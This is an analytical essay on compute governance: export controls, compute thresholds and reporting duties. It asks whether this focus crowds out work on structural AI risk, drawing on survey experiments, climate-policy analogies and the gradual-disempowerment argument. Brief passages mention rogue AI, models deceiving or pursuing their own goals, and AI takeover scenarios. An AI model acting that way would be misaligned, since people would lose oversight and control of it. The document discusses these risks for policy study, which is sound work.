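# Does the Focus on Compute Governance Crowd Out Work on Structural AI Risk?

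## Compute controls, structural risk and three meanings of crowding out

Compute governance is policy that influences artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, or "compute". Developers need compute to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Examples include chip export controls, requirements to report large training runs, and laws that apply to developers who use more than a set amount of compute to train a model. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and both the United States and Europe have since introduced other compute-based rules.

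Structural risk is the risk of harm that AI causes by changing incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, without any single accident or malicious act. For example, wages can fall or a few firms can come to dominate a market even if every AI system involved works as its makers intended.

Critics of compute governance say that it crowds out work on structural risk. Some come from AI ethics. Others write about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. These critics argue that a policy built around chips and training runs draws governments' attention towards sudden catastrophes caused by the most advanced models, and away from slower change. Defenders answer that compute oversight is one tool among several and can support changes in law, tax and labour policy that keep people in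 control of institutions. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different things, because "crowding out" covers three different claims and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Developers make an AI model from three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Published data and algorithms are easy to copy, and governments have struggled to prevent it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object, and while one person is using it, others can't. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) builds the best-known case for compute governance on that difference. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper names four properties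 that make compute governable.

Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, and quantifiable, since an official can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so a government with influence over a few firms has influence over the world's supply. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when the paper appeared.

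These properties matter mainly because compute affects what AI systems can do. Sastry and colleagues noted that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that more compute had reliably brought more capability. They treated compute as a rough proxy for risk, to be replaced or supplemented as direct tests of capability improve.

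The paper identifies three functions of compute in governance. Visibility is knowledge of who develops and uses advanced AI, which a regulator might gain by requiring cloud companies to report very large computing jobs or by keeping an international registry of chips. Allocation is influence over which systems get built, when and by whom. A government does this when it gives university researchers subsidised computing time. Enforcement is the ability to ensure that rules are followed, for instance by withholding chips from a developer that breaks safety law, or by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run can start. The paper's contributors differed considerably over which of these mechanisms would be desirable. They also wrote that compute governance "is not the whole story of AI governance".

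Sastry and colleagues argued that governments need rules on the development of AI as well as its use. In most industries, the law concentrates on how people sell and use a product. The AI equivalent is a deployment rule, which applies because of how or where someone uses a system, regardless of how much compute went into training it. Sastry and colleagues expected any regime for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to include deployment rules, but they thought such rules inadequate against the most severe risks. Copies of a trained model run on modest hardware and are hard to find, and a single use, such as designing a pathogen, can do damage far from where it took place. Tracking compute was one way to monitor development, and they thought compute was probably the most feasible input to track. Their argument doesn't require a legislature to give up deployment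 rules in exchange for development controls, though a legislature with limited time may do so anyway.

The main levers now in use or under discussion are these:

- Export controls require a licence before a company ships advanced chips, or the machines for making them, to certain countries.
- Remote-access controls extend export controls to rented chips; according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China.
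- Training-compute thresholds attach legal duties to models above a certain number of FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers): 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California.
- Reporting duties oblige developers to tell a regulator about large models, and in the EU, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains, the duty can arise before training has finished.
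- Know-your-customer rules make cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of compute.
- Public compute programmes give researchers and public bodies access to chips that they could not afford, and California's frontier AI law set up a consortium to plan one, CalCompute, as AGORA's *California SB 53* records.
- Subsidies for chip factories shift where the world's compute comes from.
- On-chip mechanisms would count a chip's operations or stop it from working without a licence, but engineers have yet to build them for this purpose.

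Some of these controls are backed by large fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Others did not last. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced compute-based reporting in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. US export policy loosened and then tightened in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. In November the agency closed the remote-access gap and added licence requirements for five more countries.

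Compute controls also work less well in practice than in theory. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that its suppliers shipped without a licence. Sellers can easily exclude a buyer only if they know who the buyer is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Ansari also expects chip-making to become less concentrated over time, which would weaken much of the case for compute controls. Supporters therefore have a reason to push for these controls now, though critics have reason to worry about the work that would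 be delayed as a result.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk as a separate category goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They observed that analysts tended to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, such as someone who makes a deepfake, a realistic fake video, to disrupt an election. They called for a third perspective, structure, which considers how AI changes the environment in which people and organisations act. For example, if AI makes it steadily more attractive to replace workers with machines, people lose their jobs even though no system has failed and nobody meant them harm.

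The perspectives differ in the remedies they suggest. Someone looking for an accident or misuse focuses on the last step before the harm, and wants the engineer to be more careful or the criminal to be stopped. In a structural case, the level of risk would stay much the same even if any one person behaved better. The paper's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but contested reading, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. Allan Dafoe returned to the theme in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, using the example of the combustion engine. It brought urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one individual or group for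 them.

Structural risk therefore goes beyond the present-day harms that critics of compute governance often link it with, and can include processes that end in sudden catastrophe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave labour displacement and monopoly as examples, but they spent longer on nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its deterrent and strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

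The category also overlaps with accidents and misuse. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. One researcher could reasonably classify the death as an accident and another as a structural harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on the 2019 article, notes that a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. Any study that counts how much attention structural risk receives will have the same problem.

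### Neglect, displacement and conflict

People use "crowding out" to make three different claims. The weakest is neglect, the claim that structural risk receives little attention or money, whatever the cause. Displacement is the claim that structural risk receives less attention or money than it would have if compute governance had received less. Conflict is the claim that a compute control itself worsens a structural risk or makes an institutional remedy harder to achieve.

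Researchers can test for neglect by counting, without establishing its cause. They can code policy documents by the risks they cover, add up grants, or list what staff at regulators and think tanks work on. They need something to compare the count with, to judge whether it is little, and a stated rule for borderline cases like the Uber crash.

Displacement is much harder to show, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the focus on compute. A researcher might compare two similar governments of which only one adopted compute rules, or follow one funder before and after it took up the subject. Documents can also help if they record that a legislator traded away a labour clause to save a compute threshold, or that a manager moved staff from structural work to compute work. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 is a poor test of whether removing compute rules makes room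 for structural work in Washington. The order contained many AI measures besides compute reporting, and revoking them all at once shows only that the government wanted less regulation.

To establish conflict, a critic has to name a particular control, explain how it does harm and show that the harm occurs. One candidate is a licensing regime that only the largest companies can afford, which would make AI easier to supervise but concentrate power over it. Such a conflict doesn't depend on how much funding or media attention structural risk receives. A badly designed chip rule could make the risk worse even if work on it were well funded.

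A small share of attention shows that structural risk is neglected, but not why. Compute governance might have taken its place. But it might also be that remedies for structural risk are hard to write into a statute, that companies lobby harder against labour rules than against reporting duties, or that labour and competition agencies do the work under other names and nobody counts it as AI policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned in 2019 that AI policy risked covering too narrow a range of problems, more than three years before the first US chip controls of October 2022. Compute governance cannot have caused the gap they saw, although it could have widened it since.

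Their article also suggests where displacement would be most likely. They wrote that, in practice, the biggest obstacle to structural interventions within a country tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. Where a few qualified people have to cover everything, a new compute regime could well take them away from other work. But trade and national-security agencies do much of the work on export controls, and their officials would be unlikely to draft labour law if the controls did not exist.

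### A simple model

Let c be effort on compute governance and s be effort on structural risk, both measured in the same unit, such as dollars or full-time staff. If c rises by Δc and this causes s to change by Δs, the displacement claim is about the ratio Δs/Δc. At −1, every extra dollar for compute work takes a dollar from structural work, which is full displacement. At 0, the two are independent. At −0.2, structural work loses twenty cents for each dollar compute work gains, which is partial displacement. A positive ratio means the two kinds of work support each other.

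An accounting identity shows how much full displacement takes for granted. An organisation's budget B is the sum of c, s and everything else it pays for, r. It follows that

Δs = ΔB − Δc − Δr

If B and r both stay fixed, then Δs = −Δc and the ratio is −1. The ratio moves away from −1 if the rise in compute work brings new money into the budget or takes money from something other than structural risk. Critics who treat AI policy as having a single fixed budget assume that neither happens.

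Shares of spending can mislead. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on AI policy in its first year, with $90 million going to compute governance and $10 million to structural risk. In its fifth year it spends $400 million, with $380 million going to compute governance and $20 million to structural risk. The share for structural risk has halved from 10% to 5% while the amount has doubled, so a critic could accurately cite the share and a defender the amount. Neither number gives Δs/Δc, which depends on what the foundation would have spent on structural risk in the fifth year if compute spending had stayed at $90 million.

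| Structural spending in year five if compute had stayed at $90 million | Change due to the extra $290 million for compute | Δs/Δc | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | +$10 million | +0.03 | Slight mutual support |
| $20 million | none | 0 | Independence |
| $49 million | −$29 million | −0.10 | Partial displacement |
| $310 million | −$290 million | −1 | Full displacement |

Every row fits the same accounts. Full displacement would mean that the foundation would otherwise have put all its new money into structural risk, which few foundations would do. Partial displacement is easier to believe and is compatible with a doubled budget, so neither the critic's figure nor the defender's shows whether crowding out occurred. The growth of both budgets also doesn't show that one kind of work helped the other, because a wave of public worry about AI could raise c and s together without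 either affecting the other.

The model measures effort, so it leaves out conflict. If a chip rule makes the underlying problem worse, s can stay at $20 million but buy less protection than before. A negative ratio is also not always bad. In his Future of Humanity Institute essay, Dafoe notes that different lines of work on AI risk are sometimes substitutes, where progress on one leaves less for another to do, as when better management of competition between AI developers reduces the burden on safety research. They are sometimes complements, as when technical methods for verifying what AI developers do make international agreements easier to reach. If compute oversight solved part of a structural problem, spending less on the rest of it could be sensible.

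Economists have studied the same ratio for decades in charitable giving, where government grants may displace private gifts. The model's −1 is what IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* calls perfect crowding out, in which each public dollar removes one private dollar. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, traces that result to the strong assumption that donors care only about their own consumption and the charity's total resources, and are indifferent to whether they give freely or through taxes. The result no longer follows under more realistic assumptions. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, found a negative correlation in about two-thirds of previous estimates, whereas the IZA article reports little evidence that public spending crowds out gifts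 of time and money. Both findings can be true, since a correlation can be negative and still far from −1. Charities are a loose analogy for AI policy, but this evidence is a reason to expect partial effects and not to assume their sign.

Public attention seems more likely to be fixed in supply, because a newspaper has one front page and a reader has limited time. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), Zhu proposed that issues compete for a public agenda of limited capacity, so that one gains only what others lose. He tested a mathematical model of this on three issues of the time and found that some competed with each other, while in other cases attention to one issue drew attention to another, but not the reverse. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022), a study of the US public agenda from 1958 to 2020, still called it an unsettled question whether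 issues mainly compete or mainly help each other.

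## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Many critics of compute governance build on the older distraction argument, which holds that warnings about AI catastrophe draw concern and action away from harms already occurring. This argument depends on the assumption that issues compete for attention, and research on public agendas has not settled whether they do.

Two documents brought the argument to prominence in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months. In May AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper about "stochastic parrots", an influential criticism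 of large language models, replied to the March letter by calling for attention to the harms of systems already in use. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, also warned against mistaking science fiction for science and said that AI's real risks had already arrived. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answered the May statement, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that company leaders who believed AI might soon kill everyone ought to shut down their data centres.

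### What the argument needs

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Warnings of catastrophe win a lot of attention from the public, journalists or governments.
2. Present harms get less attention as a result.
3. Governments and funders therefore do less about those harms.

Critics can easily support the claim that the warnings won attention. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) notes that existential risk from AI had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is harder to explain why this should draw attention away from present harms, and critics give different explanations.

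Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objects to warnings of catastrophe for two reasons. It argues that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that once people accept that superintelligence is coming, they treat it as a fixed constraint on every other policy choice, when they should treat it as one outcome that policy can promote or prevent. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the loudest warnings come from people building the AI systems they warn about, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* holds that those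 most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

These explanations call for different evidence. If attention is limited, hearing about catastrophe should make people care less about bias or job loss, which a survey can test. Such a survey wouldn't test Nature's reasons, which are about power, because executives could gain influence over policy even if every voter stayed just as worried about present harms.

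Price, a philosopher, replied to the editorial with a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after engineers warned that cold could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. Extinction would kill eight billion, so Price places a very heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to set that risk aside. This is a good answer to people who would dismiss catastrophic risk altogether, but it doesn't settle how much attention should move from present harms to catastrophic risks, and Price wants one community to work on both. His rule also supports concern about gradual disempowerment, because a permanent loss of human influence would be a disaster on a similar scale.

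### From talk of catastrophe to compute

Most of these critics object to a way of talking about AI. The March letter asked for a limit on training, but Mittelstadt and Wachter objected to the fears behind it. The distraction argument applies to compute governance only if compute rules depend on the same warnings or use up the same attention.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) criticises machine-learning researchers for giving less emphasis to AI's medium- and long-term effects on society than to misuse, deception by models and rogue AI. Hazra and colleagues cite evidence that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, and that posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Their remedies include modernised unemployment insurance, retraining, royalties for people whose work trains AI models,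 and a larger role for unions. In the terms used above, this is a claim of neglect. They show that labour gets less emphasis than they think it deserves, but not that it would get more if researchers stopped working on rogue AI.

They come closest to discussing compute policy when they consider slowing AI down. They see some logic in it but doubt that it would work, since development could move elsewhere and geopolitical motives are often involved. The same objection applies to chip export controls. But doubting that restraint would work doesn't show that it would take anything from workers.

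The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, treats concentrated compute as a structural problem in itself in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. In its account, AI developers came to rely on ever larger amounts of data and computing power after about 2012, when it became clear that scale alone improved results. This benefited the few firms that already owned the data centres. New companies can now enter the market only by renting infrastructure from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so their success strengthens those three firms. AI Now points out that this argument doesn't depend on AI working badly. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) draws a related distinction, separating job displacement and the concentration of power from the speculative risk of misaligned superintelligence.

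AI Now does criticise particular compute policies. It argues that US subsidies for chip manufacturing enriched companies instead of workers, that the supposed race with China is used to justify industrial policy and avoid regulation, and that tax exemptions for data centres take money from schools, roads and libraries. The last is a displacement claim, but the exemptions support building compute, not overseeing it. AI Now proposes breaking up big technology companies and regulating AI throughout its life cycle, which would increase government intervention in the compute business with the aim of spreading power more widely. A supporter of compute reporting could agree with much of this programme.

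The order of events also weakens the premise that warnings of catastrophe led to compute governance. The first US chip controls, the most forceful compute control in use, came some months before the pause letter and the extinction statement, so the warnings of 2023 can't have produced them. Reporting duties and training-compute thresholds came later and were motivated more by worries about frontier models. If the distraction argument is sound, it therefore counts against thresholds more than against export controls.

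### A philosophical test of the premises

Opponents of the existential-risk view have mostly made their case in the press, and few philosophers had examined it closely before Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstructed the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from present harms. They asked whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract people from present harms.

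Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably set off both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also found little sign that companies steer discussion towards future risks. Google's chief executive, for instance, called the biased output of the company's image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

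They concluded that the evidence mostly doesn't support the argument. Their reasons vary in strength. The point about ChatGPT is good because it explains why investment and warnings rose together without either causing the other. The company and California examples are single cases, and the veto is much weaker evidence now that California has a frontier AI law. They also cite Grunewald (2023), who found that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that ethics organisations continued to receive money. Like the foundation's doubled budget in the earlier example, this doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings.

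Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction. Someone worried about toxic output would work on cleaning training data, which might do nothing against a system pursuing its own goals, and time spent on one problem is not available for the other. They also restrict "existential risk" to human extinction, so their conclusion doesn't cover disputes about sudden versus gradual loss of control. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter.

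### What alarming headlines do to public concern

The best direct evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

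In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic, which was AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. For consistency, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about possible outcomes in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings. The adjusted P-value indicates how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below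 0.05.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
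| Capability, immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If concern were a fixed quantity, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimated effects on those ratings are positive, although only one of them is clearly different from zero. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact.

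The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People who had read about extinction seemed to think that bias or job loss would matter a little less, perhaps because those harms look small next to the end of humanity. Study 3 repeated the test with a larger sample and found no drop. Its coefficient and unadjusted P-value imply a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes the Study 2 result. The drop may have been chance, but the studies also differed in procedure. In Study 2, half the sample was British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. Hoes and Gilardi's summary, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more accurate than their title.

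This survey experiment has limits that matter for policy. Participants answered just after reading five headlines, so the design can't detect the effect of years of coverage, which might wear off or build up. They were also members of the public, recruited through a survey website. Legislators, who have staff, lobbyists and full timetables, may respond quite differently.

A less obvious limit is that the rating scales didn't make people choose between risks. Someone could give every risk a nine out of ten, but parliamentary time and grant budgets are finite, so people whose worries haven't changed may still disagree about what to do first. Also, the immediate harms in the study included job losses, bias and misinformation. Job loss is often a structural risk, but the result is less informative about monopoly or the slow weakening of institutions.

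The reported effects concern only whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi also had a group that read about immediate harms, but whether those headlines made people less worried about catastrophe is outside the distraction hypothesis. Some people who work on catastrophic risk do complain of the reverse, saying that the association with AI ethics has made "safety" a suspect word in the Trump administration. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a philosophical version of the distraction hypothesis, which they call the argument from human frailty. It holds that correcting familiar failings such as carelessness and malice would deal with existential risk as well, so scenarios of AI takeover need few resources of their own. They found this unconvincing, partly because nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying the scenarios.

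### Public opinion and advocacy coalitions

When the Zurich study appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons. He distinguished between distraction in individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, and distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thought events had borne out neither. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, despite their general unwillingness to work together.

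His distinction is useful even to someone who disagrees with his conclusion, because one kind of distraction can occur without the other. Voters' concerns might stay the same while a minister's advisers all take up the same subject. Narayanan's view of coalitions is an informed observer's reading of events, and it isn't backed by evidence as systematic as the experiments on individuals.

A second study of the public suggests that the coalitions matter more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages. This method, called maximum difference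 scaling, forces people to choose, unlike the Zurich rating scales.

Jobs scored highest, and children also scored very well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the UK summit, while searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

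A message with so little influence on the public seems unlikely to distract people from jobs. But the test doesn't show that structural risk in general mobilises people. Inequality, which is as structural as any of the six themes, was among the messages that respondents more often picked as least persuasive. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility. The scores are also relative, so a theme can come last and still move some people, and people who choose a message in a survey may not go on to write to a representative. Trippenbach and his co-authors work in campaigning and policy organisations and want the public to press for regulation, so they tested which messages persuade people rather than whether any of them distract from other harms.

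They also argue that elites and institutions largely decide what happens to issues the public gives low priority. In their June 2025 polling in five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Licensing rules for chips and thresholds in FLOP are even further from most voters' concerns, so the study's results matter less for compute governance. If concern about catastrophe has displaced concern about structural risk, it has probably done so among officials, advisers and funders, whom neither study examined.

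Evidence about those people is thin. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares one manifesto-like text from each of three camps to see how pictures of AI risk influence governance priorities, but such texts show what a camp asks for more readily than what it displaces. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues. Writers on gradual disempowerment explain more fully how institutions neglect slow dangers, a tendency they call policy myopia.

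### Lessons from climate policy

Climate researchers have asked similar questions for longer. Their "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that concern about the environment falls when other worries rise, and studies of the 2008 recession seemed to support it. The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harsher test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into the country's lockdown.

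Concern about climate change hardly changed. On three of four questions about its seriousness, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Agreement that climate change is real and caused by people rose very slightly. Even in lockdown, 55% of respondents called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33% who chose Covid-19.

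Evensen and colleagues found a different pattern for attention when they examined almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Attention therefore seems more finite than worry, at least on one social media platform. Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry, so their results do not rule out the possibility that newspapers and parliaments stopped discussing bias while participants still cared about it.

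Other evidence on worry is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites studies in which concern about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the finite pool of worry hypothesis with affect generalisation, the hypothesis that worry about one danger spreads to others. The first Zurich experiment fits affect generalisation better, since headlines about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm.

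Two differences limit the comparison. A virus and a warming climate are separate subjects, whereas extinction and biased hiring software both concern AI and often the same companies. A reminder of one may therefore easily bring the other to mind, which makes distraction less likely. But Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change, after years of familiarity, has become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry. Concern about AI's effect on institutions is much newer, so another worry might displace it more easily.

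None of these studies tests whether one policy displaces another. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in 2019, in six experiments on support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The other policy was a "nudge", a measure that changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option. In this case, energy companies would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless the households opted out. In the first experiment, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer, compared with 55% when they could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

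The effect varied in size and was not always significant, but a similar pattern appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Of these graduates, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, and 59% did when asked about the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so people weren't simply unwilling to back two policies at once. The researchers concluded that the nudge gave people false hope that the problem could be solved without much cost.

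This resembles compute governance more closely than anything about headlines does. Most voters wouldn't notice the cost of a training-compute threshold, while higher taxes or stronger labour law would cost some people a lot. A government that has enacted a threshold can say it has regulated AI, which may satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded more. It could also satisfy a busy legislator, without anyone worrying less about jobs.

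Another of the experiments suggests when to expect this. When the researchers paired the carbon tax with a nudge about retirement saving, support for the tax was 44% with or without the nudge. With the green energy nudge, it fell from 45% to 26%. A small measure seems to displace a larger one only if people think both address the same problem. If the public sees compute rules as protection against dangerous models, those rules should therefore do little harm to labour or competition policy. They could do more harm if people see all these policies as "AI regulation" and consider the matter dealt with.

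When the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and support for the nudge stayed about the same. If AI policy works similarly, supporters of compute thresholds could prevent much of the displacement by saying that a threshold does nothing for wages or market power. The experiments used hypothetical choices and an unrelated subject, so the size of any effect in AI policy is unknown. Researchers could measure it by asking people, or legislators' staff, whether they support a costly labour or tax measure, with and without a compute threshold on the same list.

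## The argument from gradual disempowerment

If a compute threshold persuades legislators that they have dealt with AI, they may neglect the risks it doesn't address. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system did what its designers intended. They called this process gradual disempowerment.

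### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people influence them deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions depend on people. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If an institution treats these people badly enough, they can strike, leave or refuse orders. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

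AI could remove institutions' dependence on people's labour and thought. When a system does a job better or more cheaply than a person, employers have a good reason to use it, and they may lose business to competitors if they don't. An institution that can manage without people has less reason to look after them. People's deliberate influence also weakens, because those who earn nothing have less to spend and less to bargain with.

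Most people depend on wages. If AI does their work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and businesses produce less of what everyone else needs. AI systems also take over decisions about investment and purchasing, so fewer people have a say in what the economy is for.

In culture, ideas have always needed people to create and spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems that write, perform and keep people company could spread an idea whether or not it was good for anyone.

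A state that raised its money from AI companies would no longer depend on its citizens' work, and would have little incentive to represent them. It could also use AI to influence what citizens believe and how they behave, which would make it harder for them to organise protests.

Each of these changes makes the others worse. An industry that profits from replacing people can spend the money lobbying for laws that let it replace more of them, and those laws will be popular in a culture that admires AI. Normally people use one system to correct another, as when voters make a government regulate an industry. That stops working if people lose influence over all the systems at once. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this loss could become permanent and might even end in extinction, since people need food, land and energy that could be put to other uses in an economy not run for their benefit.

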